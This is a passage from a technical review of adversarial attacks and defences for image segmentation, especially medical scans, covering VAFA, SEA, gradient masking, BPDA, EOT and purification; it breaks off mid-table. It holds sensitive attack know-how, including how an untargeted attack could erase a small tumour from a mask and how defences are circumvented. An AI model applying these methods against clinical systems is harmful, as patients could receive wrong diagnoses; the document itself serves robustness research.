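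VAFA's damage seems to depend little on the model's details. On BTCV, one Mamba network lost 57.7 points when VAFA's perturbations were made on the U-Net and 60.6 when they were made using the Mamba network's own gradients. When Malik and colleagues separated VAFA's changes by frequency, the low frequencies caused most of the damage, so VAFA may work by degrading broad shapes and contrast that every model needs. Neither study reports a control with the same large value in every table entry, which would show how much the learned table adds.

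This finding also matters for defences that suppress fine detail, such as LNG-SWR's wavelet filter. The LNG-SWR tests used PGD and SSAH, an attack that concentrates on high frequencies, but not VAFA.

Transferred VAFA attacks also varied in strength. Lowering q_max from 30 to 20 reduced the average loss from U-Net perturbations from 43 points to 11 on BTCV, but left it at 49 on AbdomenCT-1k. Malik and colleagues don't explain the difference. On Hecktor, the only dataset whose labels are all tumours, the transferred VAFA attack did less damage than one-step FGSM, which lowered the other models' scores by 12.7 points. An attacker who wants to alter a tumour's segmentation therefore can't assume that the abdominal results will carry over.

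The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways. Malik and colleagues trained the surrogate and the attacked models on the same dataset with the same method, and the attacks used the correct masks. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) notes that transfer depends on similar training as well as similar design. An attacker without a company's private training scans would probably do worse, although public datasets might be a reasonable substitute.

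Malik and colleagues also tested the transferred attacks on SAM-Med3D, a promptable model trained on a large collection of 3D medical scans. Their detailed results don't include scores on unperturbed scans, but PGD perturbations hardly transfer, so the scores under PGD can serve as a rough baseline. Dice was lower under VAFA perturbations generated using the U-Net than under PGD, by 7 points on BTCV, 13 on ACDC and 7 on AbdomenCT-1k.

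These losses are much smaller than those of the other models, and Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to large-scale training. But SAM-Med3D also has a different design, and a prompt that points to the right organ may help it find the outline, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training data. On Hecktor, SAM-Med3D scored only 36 to 37 under either attack.

None of these models had adversarial training, so the transfer results don't show whether it would help. *SegTrans* (2025), which introduces a transfer attack on segmentation models for everyday photographs, reports that adversarial training weakened the attack only slightly and left mean IoU below 40%. In *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025) present a newer frequency attack on medical scans that they say transfers better and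 needs less computation.

### From damage to a chosen mask

VAFA is an untargeted attack, so its success doesn't show that an attacker could use it to produce a particular outline. In principle, the attacker could replace the Dice loss against the correct mask with one that rewards overlap with a target mask, but neither medical study tried this. Rounding may give the attacker too little control to produce a chosen outline, since it can only move each coefficient to a nearby multiple of q. An attacker might be able to remove a faint lesion from the mask by blurring it, but be unable to add a convincing new one.

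A mask-targeted attack that stays within the training budget uses the same set of allowed perturbations as PGD training, but a different loss. VAFA uses a different set, so the failure of PGD training against VAFA is no evidence that it would fail against a mask-targeted attack. It might still fail, because PGD searches for the most damaging perturbations during training, and one that moves a margin by two pixels may never appear, even though the budget allows it.

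As published, ASMA uses a different loss and also allows larger perturbations than the usual budget. If it defeated an adversarially trained model, the cause could be the targeted loss, the larger perturbations or both.

Developers can train against several kinds of perturbation at once. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier methods that usually combine L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and studies how to adapt a model when a new kind appears. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from training on several threats, and from other approaches to broad robustness, as limited so far. Hanif and colleagues did not train a model on PGD and VAFA together, which would have been the obvious way to seek protection against both. Dietrich and McShannon tested a different defence, input filters,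 on ultrasound and found that its success also depended on the kind of attack.

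## How stronger attacks overturned robustness claims for segmentation

Most attacks on defended medical models used one to twenty steps. Researchers working on everyday photographs have re-tested published defences with hundreds of steps and with losses designed for segmentation. Under these attacks, several models that had looked robust labelled almost every pixel wrong. None of the medical studies described so far includes a comparable re-test, so any conclusion about scans is an inference.

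### Why segmentation is hard to attack

An attacker only has to change one label to fool a classifier. An untargeted attack on a segmentation model tries to change the label of every pixel in an image, which can be more than 100,000 labels, with a single perturbation. Croce and colleagues call this a much harder optimisation problem. Weak attacks also make a model look more robust than it is, because every pixel label they fail to change raises its robust score.

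The standard cross-entropy loss adds to the difficulty. Each PGD step tries to raise the loss summed over all pixels, so the pixels with the largest gradients have the most influence on its direction. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class at a pixel, the loss there is −log p. The gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p. Compare a pixel that the model still labels correctly with one that it already labels wrongly:

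```
still right,   p = 0.90:   gradient size = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10
already wrong, p = 0.01:   gradient size = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99
```

The wrong pixel contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as the correct one, although the attacker gains nothing by making it more wrong. If every pixel resembles one of these two and nine tenths are already misclassified, the remaining tenth supplies only about 1% of the total gradient, and the attack may never change those pixels. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem, because they succeed once the image's single label is wrong.

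In a mask-targeted attack, the gradient is small at pixels that already match the target mask and largest at those whose predictions are furthest from it. Targeted PGD therefore largely avoids wasting effort on matching pixels, though it could still get stuck in other ways.

### Changing how much each pixel counts

SegPGD, an attack designed for segmentation, multiplies the loss of correctly labelled pixels by 1 − λ and that of wrongly labelled pixels by λ. At step t of T, λ = (t − 1)/(2T), so the wrongly labelled pixels have no weight at first and almost as much as the others by the end. CosPGD weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the model's scores, after a sigmoid function, and the correct label. Masked cross-entropy excludes wrongly labelled pixels, as DAG does.

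Croce and colleagues also built an attack on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here the two are the model's class probabilities and the correct label. The gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size

```
½ · p · (1 − p) · log( (1 + p) / p )
```

which shrinks to zero as p does. For the two example pixels, the losses give these gradient sizes:

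| Loss | Still right, p = 0.90 | Already wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.023 |

The CosPGD figures assume a two-class model with equal and opposite scores, and treat the weight as a constant. With SegPGD, the misclassified pixel overtakes the correctly classified one after about 18% of the steps. With the Jensen-Shannon loss, the misclassified pixel's gradient falls to 0.003 if p drops to 0.001.

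Masking misclassified pixels can make an attack oscillate, because later steps may return those pixels to the correct label. Croce and colleagues suspect that this matters most at small perturbation budgets, where many pixels are only barely misclassified. At large budgets, misclassified pixels rarely revert, and masking helps focus the attack on pixels that are still classified correctly.

The Jensen-Shannon loss is a questionable choice for a targeted attack, because a pixel with a very low probability of the target class gets almost no gradient. Croce and colleagues used it for their targeted example with "grass" and "sky". The defended model's mask barely changed, but some of this apparent resistance may come from the loss. Croce and colleagues left a targeted version of their full set of attacks to future work.

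They also designed an attack on mean IoU. Written with true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the IoU of a class can't exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly:

```
IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)  ≤  TP / (TP + FN) = accuracy for that class
```

Mean IoU cannot exceed the average of the class accuracies, so an attack that lowers this average also lowers the upper bound on mean IoU. To lower the average, Croce and colleagues divide each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of training pixels in its class. If liver voxels outnumbered tumour voxels by a thousand to one, each tumour voxel would count a thousand times as much as a liver voxel. An attack on plain pixel accuracy would gain little from misclassifying the tumour.

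### A budget that starts large and shrinks

Even with better losses, attacks sometimes got stuck. When Croce and colleagues raised the budget far enough, accuracy fell to zero, so the gradients did contain useful information. They therefore let the attack begin outside the permitted budget. For a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, it runs as follows:

```
90 steps   with a budget of 16/255
clip the perturbation to 12/255
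90 steps   with a budget of 12/255
clip the perturbation to 8/255
120 steps  with a budget of 8/255
```

The final perturbation stays within the permitted budget. In almost every comparison, this schedule did more damage than 300 steps at a fixed budget or three restarts of 100 steps each.

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs a 300-step schedule once with each of three losses, for a total of 900 steps per image: masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and Jensen-Shannon. For accuracy, SEA keeps the worst of the three results on each image. Increasing the steps per loss from 50 to 300 lowered the scores substantially, but a further increase to 500 lowered them by only about 0.1 points.

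### What SEA did to defended models

DDC-AT was a prominent form of adversarial training for segmentation. Its developers had reported robust models on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The DDC-AT model that Croce and colleagues tested labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly on clean images, but only 0.2% under SEA at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255.

Better losses had exposed most of this weakness before SEA. CosPGD left DDC-AT with 4.5% accuracy at 8/255 and SegPGD left it with 2.1%, when Croce and colleagues ran both for 300 steps. SEA made a much larger difference to a model with some real robustness, their own best-known PASCAL VOC model:

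| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

The choice of attack hardly matters at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but at 12/255 testing with CosPGD alone would give twice the accuracy that SEA leaves. The gap in mean IoU is even wider, at 26.4% under CosPGD and 5.5% under SEA.

A transferred attack would have been even more misleading. One defended model had 69.1% clean accuracy on ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes plus background. Its accuracy fell only to 68.6% under perturbations of 8/255 made on an ordinary model of the same design, but to 33.3% under SEA.

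### Attack steps, epochs and starting weights

SEA also let Croce and colleagues compare ways of training. A segmentation network usually contains a backbone, the part that extracts features, and developers usually start it from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Croce and colleagues started some networks from an ordinary classifier and others from one that had already had adversarial training. They then trained every network on perturbed images alone, with a budget of 4/255. These are the pixel accuracies on PASCAL VOC under SEA:

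| Starting backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |

The first row shows that training settings that work for classifiers can fail for segmentation. Two attack steps and 50 epochs are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but here they produced a model with excellent clean accuracy and almost no robustness. At 4/255, using more steps, more epochs or a robust backbone each largely solved the problem.

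Starting from a robust backbone mainly saves training time. With five attack steps, an ordinary backbone reached practically the same accuracy after 300 epochs as a robust one after 50. The choice of backbone mattered more on ADE20K, where accuracy at 4/255 after 128 epochs with two attack steps was 0.4% from an ordinary backbone and 45.9% from a robust one.

Pixel accuracy makes all of these models look more robust than they are. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC's validation set, according to Halmosi and colleagues. A program that labelled every pixel as background would score about 74% under any attack, slightly more than the best model's 71.7% at 8/255. That model does preserve some objects, since its mean IoU is 34.6%, but its accuracy alone does not show this.

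### Mixing clean and perturbed images

DDC-AT has another feature that turned out to matter. Half of the images in each training batch are clean. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, compared such models with one trained on perturbed images alone. They used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and a budget of about 8/255. The table gives mean IoU:

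| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DDC-AT, half perturbed | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| PGD, half perturbed | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| PGD, all perturbed | 42.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Halmosi and Jelasity's own attack, CIRA+, raises the cross-entropy while pushing the backbone's features towards a random vector. Under PGD, even with 120 steps, the models trained on half-perturbed batches look more robust than the one trained on fully perturbed batches, but under CIRA+ their robustness falls to that of an undefended model. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesise that half-clean batches make the gradients less useful to PGD.

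CIRA+ also has a targeted version, which could be useful for testing medical models. It moves the attacked image's features towards those of another image whose correct mask is the one the attacker wants. The attacker therefore needs such an image for every target mask. These images would have been available in the tests of ASMA.

Halmosi and colleagues then extended the comparison to 22 defended models on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. Their ten attacks included four variants based on SEA and two of their own that use the Adam optimiser. The other four search for the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of damage, and the researchers clipped these perturbations to 8/255.

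Twelve of the models were trained on batches in which half the images were clean, and none of them kept more than 0.51% accuracy when each image was scored under the attack that worked best on it. The eight models that Halmosi and colleagues trained on perturbed images alone kept 39% to 48% on PASCAL VOC and 48% to 70% on Cityscapes. For plain PGD training, they changed only the share of perturbed images, so the mix of clean and perturbed images is a convincing explanation for the difference.

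The fully perturbed models gained this protection but segmented clean images much less accurately. On PASCAL VOC, their clean mean IoU was 23% to 25%, compared with 69% after ordinary training. Under attack, most of the pixels they still classified correctly were background, and their accuracy on object pixels was only 8% to 9%.

Measured robustness also depended heavily on the choice of attack. One DDC-AT model for Cityscapes had an image-averaged IoU of 49.6% on clean images. One of the ten attacks reduced this only to 45.3%, which alone would suggest that the model was almost completely robust, but another reduced it to 0.6%.

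### Small objects and stray pixels

The two remaining models were Croce and colleagues' own, with a robust backbone and five attack steps in training. They were the best of the 22, with clean scores close to those of ordinary models. Under the ten attacks, the smaller one, called Tiny, had these results on PASCAL VOC:

| Measure | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8% | 71.8% |
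| Mean IoU, pixels pooled over all images | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| Mean IoU, averaged over images | 74.1% | 13.2% |

The slightly larger version fell from 75.1% to 12.9% on the last measure. Halmosi and colleagues suggest this may be because the models preserve large objects at the expense of small ones, since missing small objects hardly lowers accuracy or pooled IoU. Their example masks fit this explanation, as the attacks erased small birds completely but left much of a large bird.

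Erased objects probably don't explain the whole fall in Tiny's image-averaged IoU. One attack cut it to 20.0% but left accuracy at 92.4% and pooled IoU at 69.1%, both close to the clean values. If a photograph contained one object and the background kept an IoU of 90%, erasing the object completely would still leave an average of 45%.

Stray pixels could lower the average IoU further. If the calculation skips classes that appear in neither mask, a single pixel wrongly labelled "sofa" adds a class with an IoU of zero. Five such pixels, each with a different absent class, would reduce the average for an image with two perfectly outlined classes from 1.00 to about 0.29. The drop to 13.2% therefore probably exaggerates the loss of small objects. The example masks and the fall in Tiny's accuracy on object pixels, from 86.4% to 53.0%, are better evidence of that loss.

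### Attacks and benchmarks since 2024

Newer studies still do not share a common standard. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models on four datasets with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. Almost all of them failed completely under L∞ attacks at 8/255, though some large models did better under L2 attacks. The main comparison covers ordinary segmentation methods, so it provides little evidence about adversarial training.

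The benchmark limits each attack to 20 steps, on the grounds that this is enough to compare models. The Cityscapes results above give reason to doubt this for defended models, because PGD ranked DDC-AT above the fully perturbed model even after 120 steps, and a different loss reversed the order.

Some evaluations still rely on older attacks. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) uses gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which it describes as the state of the art for segmentation. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained models on images in which some regions had the style of other pictures. Under an untargeted attack, some of these models dropped to about 80% of their clean accuracy and then hardly changed as the perturbation grew, which is suspicious because a working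 attack should do more damage with a larger perturbation. A targeted attack brought the most robust of them down to about 70%, so the untargeted attack had not found the worst case.

Researchers are still developing new attacks, so a model that withstands SEA may fail against a later one. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the pixels whose labels are easiest to change, then spread the perturbation to pixels the model classifies more confidently. They report that this strengthens the attack and makes models trained against it more robust. *TsallisPGD* (2026) presents another way to reweight the gradients.

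Researchers have also tested segmentation-specific attacks on medical scans. In one test by Malik and colleagues, CosPGD at 8/255 reduced an undefended 3D U-Net's Dice score to 0.23. Other models scored 0.74 to 0.88 under the same perturbations.

### From photographs to scans

The reasons to expect similar failures in medicine are how developers train their models, how long the attacks run and how large the lesions are.

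The medical studies commonly train on a mix of clean and perturbed scans, as Liu and colleagues, Ma and Liang, and Hanif and colleagues did. The twelve failures on photographs cast doubt on this approach, but they don't prove that every mixture fails. Halmosi and colleagues tested only batches in which all or half of the images were perturbed, and they name the proportion as a question for further study. A mixture with a stronger training attack or many more epochs might do better.

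The evidence about short attacks is stronger because it concerns how models are tested, not the models themselves. Even the 100 steps of PGD that Ma and Liang used may be too few, since DDC-AT kept a mean IoU of 14.3% after 120 steps but only 0.5% under a better attack. None of the medical scores therefore rules out a collapse under a stronger attack.

Some medical attacks, such as VAFA and those of Liu and colleagues, avoid the cross-entropy problem by using a loss based on Dice. For lesion pixels in a two-class model, the gradient of a standard Dice loss is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.09 for the right pixel in the earlier example and 0.01 for the wrong one, so the attack concentrates on the pixel that still needs changing. These attacks may be closer to the worst case than cross-entropy PGD with the same number of steps, but a single step is still very few.

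Lesions are often small, so an attack that maximises a loss averaged over pixels gains little by erasing them. A model trained against such an attack therefore gets few examples of perturbations that erase lesions. Daza and colleagues' smaller gains on small structures fit this pattern. Training with a Dice loss should reduce the bias, because a large background doesn't outweigh the lesion in that loss.

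Scans also differ from photographs in ways that could change the outcome:

- **Number of classes.** Medical models often have two to fourteen classes, while the photograph models had up to 151. With fewer wrong labels available, an attacker may find pixels harder to change, which weakens the inference. Stray classes also can't drag down the score of a two-class model as they can on PASCAL VOC. The attacker still needs only one wrong label, however, to erase a lesion.

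- **Three dimensions.** A 3D network can compare a lesion with the slices above and below it, which might help it resist. But an attacker can perturb those slices too. A volume of 128×128×128 voxels also has about nine times as many labels to change as the 473×473 images in Croce and colleagues' tests. This makes the attack harder to optimise and more expensive to run, so a 3D model may look more robust than it is.

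- **Standardised images.** Scans of one body region vary less than everyday photographs, and the liver is always in roughly the same place. A model could use this regularity to keep organ outlines stable. It would help much less with lesions, which can appear almost anywhere. Standardisation alone gives little protection, as the undefended pancreas network's fall to a Dice score of 0.02 showed.

- **Starting weights.** Robust ImageNet classifiers are available for photographs, but none of the medical studies described here started from a comparable robust backbone for CT or MRI. Their developers therefore had no such shortcut and needed enough attack steps and epochs, as in the experiments with an ordinary backbone. This strengthens the inference for cheap training recipes. It doesn't rule out robust medical models, because longer training worked on photographs. Models for skin or retinal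 photographs could try the existing backbones directly.

The inference is strongest for Liu and colleagues' brain-tumour networks, which took half their training loss from clean scans and were both trained and tested with one-step attacks. It is weaker for the pancreas network because Li and colleagues trained it only on perturbed scans, using five attack steps, much as the photograph models that remained robust under SEA were trained.

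The bias against small objects also means an attacker may not need a mask-targeted attack to get a believable mask. An untargeted attack that erases small objects but spares large ones could remove a small tumour from the mask and leave a believable liver.

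## Gradient masking, and the defences most prone to it

SEA and most of the other attacks described so far use a model's gradients to search for harmful perturbations, so they can fail if the gradients don't help locate them. This is called gradient masking, and it gives the model a high robust score even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget.

A model with useful gradients can get the same high score if the attack is weak, for example because the attacker took too few steps or made each step too large. Taking more, smaller steps will correct that. If the gradient is zero or points in the wrong direction, however, a thousand steps may do no better than ten, and the attacker needs another way to find a direction.

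Rounding each scan from 256 grey levels to 16, spaced 17 levels apart, masks a model's gradient but hardly makes the model safer. Moving a pixel slightly usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. But an attacker who moves every pixel by 8 levels in a chosen direction pushes about 8 in 17 of them over a rounding threshold. Each of those jumps by 17 levels, so the average change that reaches the model is still 8 levels.

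In practice, a weak attack and gradient masking can both inflate the same robustness score. When Halmosi and Jelasity attacked the DDC-AT model for street scenes, taking more PGD steps halved its robust score, and changing the loss removed nearly all the rest. The first PGD attack was therefore too short, and the model's cross-entropy gradients were also a poor guide for finding adversarial inputs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree for classifiers too, and proposes metrics for comparing models without designing a new attack for each.

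### How gradients become useless, and how attackers respond

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and describe three forms of it. They examined nine classifier defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially.

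Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence, such as rounding, is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Attackers can respond with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence in the forward pass but replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. Many defences change an image only slightly, so the simplest approximation treats the defence g as if it did nothing:

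```
forward pass:    f( g(x) )
backward pass:   ∇ₓ f( g(x) )  ≈  ∇f, computed at the point g(x)
```

In the rounding example, BPDA would give PGD a usable direction again. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it there too, the attack became far less effective or failed completely.

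Defences that change the image or the network at random on every run produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Attackers can average the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), to find a perturbation that works for most draws.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in a row, because they pass through a long chain of multiplications. If each of 1,000 steps scaled the gradient by 0.9, it would shrink by a factor of about 10⁴⁶. Athalye and colleagues avoid this chain with a change of variables. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and search over z. The gradient then passes only through h and the classifier. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) instead changes the loss so that it also measures what happens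 at intermediate steps of the defence.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masked gradients:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones | The iterative attack has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones | A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more |
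| An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails | An attacker who can change everything should always succeed |
| Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that gradient attacks miss | Useful gradients should beat guesswork |
| A larger budget doesn't increase the damage | The larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one |

The signs also apply to segmentation if damage is measured as a drop in Dice score. Each sign shows that an attack missed perturbations it should have found, but the cause may be the attack rather than the model.

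Two published results on medical scans look like gradient masking at first sight. In tests by Hanif and colleagues, a single FGSM step did more damage to UNETR++ than 20 steps of PGD. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is a sign of masking, but the network had no defence that could have masked its gradients, and the PGD settings offer a simpler explanation.

Each PGD step moved a voxel by 3 grey levels, and the limit was 4. A voxel at +4 whose gradient keeps pointing the other way takes three steps to reach −4, passing through +1 and −2. If the direction keeps changing, the voxel can finish well within the limit, while FGSM moves every voxel with a nonzero gradient to the limit. When Hanif and colleagues raised the limit to 8 grey levels and kept the same step size, both attacks lowered Dice to 67.1, which fits this explanation.

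The same pattern appears in some of the versions of UNETR++ that they retrained. These are the Dice scores with a budget of 4/255:

| Training | FGSM, one step | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| With random noise | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Against VAFA | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| Against VAFA, with consistency loss | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Against FGSM | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Against PGD | 67.8 | 67.8 |

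Masking remains possible in the networks trained with noise or against VAFA, where FGSM again did more damage than PGD. But the gap in those networks, 3.6 to 5.3 points, was similar to the 4.4 points in the undefended one, so the retraining probably didn't cause it. Repeating PGD with steps of 1/255 or less would be a simple check.

The other anomaly is in the tests of ROG by Daza and colleagues. On the version with ordinary training, the white-box FAB attack left the average Dice score at its clean value of 0.7375, doing less damage than the black-box Square attack. Masking can't be the reason, because AutoPGD used the same network's gradients to ruin most of its segmentations. FAB looks for the smallest step across a classifier's decision boundary, which it approximates as flat near the image, but in segmentation every voxel has its own boundary. Daza and colleagues suggest that this approximation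 may be ill-suited to segmentation.

The exact match with the clean score also suggests that the program returned the original scan whenever FAB failed to push Dice below the threshold for success. Smaller drops in Dice would then not show up in the average. FAB's failure did not inflate ROG's combined robust score, because Daza and colleagues took the worst result of the four attacks on each scan. But a tester who used only FAB would have wrongly concluded that an undefended model was perfectly robust.

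### Passing the checks is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of five signs may not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They give a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its developers had combined it with adversarial training and found none of the five signs.

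Popovic and colleagues attacked such models with ordinary PGD and with PGD that averages each gradient over 25 random draws. The table gives the accuracy of one model on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 78.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial, with noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

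Averaging the gradients makes no difference when attacking the model without noise, since its gradient is the same on every run. Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost ten points of robustness. With averaged gradients, the noisy model was six points less robust than the model without noise. Popovic and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, across two architectures and two budgets. The noise always helped under ordinary PGD and always hurt under PGD with averaged gradients.

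They recommend adding EOT to the checks, though they say even this may miss some cases. EOT also takes a lot of computation. They ran five restarts of ten steps with 25 draws per step, or 1,250 gradient computations per image. Averaging each of SEA's 900 steps over 25 draws would take 22,500 per image, which could be impractical for large 3D scans.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation, in which one network learns from another's probabilities, can mask gradients because of its temperature T. During training, both networks divide their scores by T before the softmax function. Afterwards, developers set T back to 1, so the softmax receives scores T times as large as those it received in training. Consider a two-class pixel with scores of 200 for the correct class and 0 for the other:

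```
in training, T = 100:   200/100 and 0/100     p = 0.88
in use, T = 1:          200 and 0             1 − p = e⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷
```

For an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Single precision rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the gradient disappears at any pixel where 1 − p is smaller than that. The pixel's label may be no harder to change, because it depends only on which class has the highest score.

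An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by T again, or by using the difference between the scores as the loss. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the scores before the softmax and reported a 100% success rate on classifiers both with and without distillation.

Distillation also masks gradients less against a targeted attack. When the attacker tries to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class, the size of the cross-entropy gradient is 1 minus that probability. At a pixel where the model gives the correct label a probability close to one, the chosen class has a probability close to zero, so the gradient is close to its maximum. A distilled model could therefore look robust in an untargeted test while its gradients remained useful for a mask-targeted attack. ASMA should also avoid gradient masking because it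 uses the class scores directly.

Liu and colleagues did not adapt their one-step attack on brain-tumour networks to distillation. The attack used a Dice loss, whose gradient shrinks wherever the model is very confident, whichever label the attacker wants. Doubling the attack's budget increased the damage, so the gradients hadn't vanished everywhere. Usable gradients would be most likely at voxels near a boundary, where models tend to be less certain. Masking at other voxels could still partly explain the good scores, and repeating the attack on the undivided class scores would test this.

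### Filtering the image

A hospital could also filter each scan in the hope of removing a perturbation before the model sees it. Dietrich and McShannon tried three versions of this on thyroid ultrasound. One slightly blurs the image and applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Another makes five randomly rescaled and blurred copies and averages the model's outputs. The third also shifts the copies, adds noise and changes their brightness, then gives more weight to outputs that agree with the majority. These were the mean Dice scores on 31 images, one for each nodule in the test set:

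| Defence | Clean | Boundary-noise attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random rescaling and blur | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote of altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All three defences helped significantly against the boundary noise, and none helped significantly against the frequency attack. The test used only 31 images, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The confidence interval for random rescaling and blur runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07.

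Under the frequency attack, the blur and median filter raised recall, the share of the nodule that the mask covers, from 0.68 to 0.75. Dietrich and McShannon calculate that this recovered 88% of the recall lost to the attack. But the same filter also raised recall on clean images, from 0.76 to 0.81, and lowered precision, the share of the mask that is really nodule. The filter seems to make the model draw larger outlines on clean and attacked images alike, so most of the gain probably doesn't come from removing the perturbation.

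The filter may also make segmentation of clean images less accurate, even though the Dice score on them did not change. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two boundaries lie while ignoring the most extreme errors, rose from 33 to 41 pixels. The distance varied widely between nodules, so the increase may be partly due to chance, but boundary errors matter if the attacker aims to shift a margin.

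Gradient masking can't explain the protection against boundary noise, because neither attack uses gradients. The test's weakness is that the attacks were not adaptive. Dietrich and McShannon made the perturbed images once, against the undefended model, and then passed them through each defence. They consider this realistic for an attacker who doesn't know that the hospital has added a filter. However, their attacker works by sending queries, and a deployed system would answer those queries with the filter in place, so the search would adapt to the filter even if the attacker didn't know about it. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks could be more effective.

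A white-box attacker would have an easier task. Blurring is differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through it, and EOT can handle the random versions. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence of this type on ImageNet classifiers, using BPDA and EOT as needed, and reduced accuracy to 0%. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) recounts that a denoising network won a 2017 competition for defences, and that defences of this kind failed once attackers knew about them.

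### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification is a more powerful form of denoising. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to the image, which is meant to drown out the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result.

This process makes gradients hard to use. It can run a deep network hundreds of times, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers. The noise makes each gradient random. Storing everything needed to compute the gradient also takes memory that grows with the number of steps, and the implementation that Kang and colleagues used for comparison could not handle more than about 30 steps.

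Their DiffAttack addresses all three problems. It compares the image at each stage of adding noise with the image at the matching stage of removing it, and rewards perturbations that push the two apart:

```
loss = classification loss  +  λ · average distance( x_t , x'_t )

x_t  = the image after t steps of adding noise
x'_t = the image at the same stage while the model removes the noise
```

This distance is available at intermediate stages, so part of the gradient has a shorter path back to the original image. The attack averages over repeated random runs. It saves only the intermediate images and recomputes one step at a time. Apart from those saved images, memory use stays nearly constant even for 1,000 steps.

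The results on CIFAR-10 show how far earlier tests had overestimated one purifier, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
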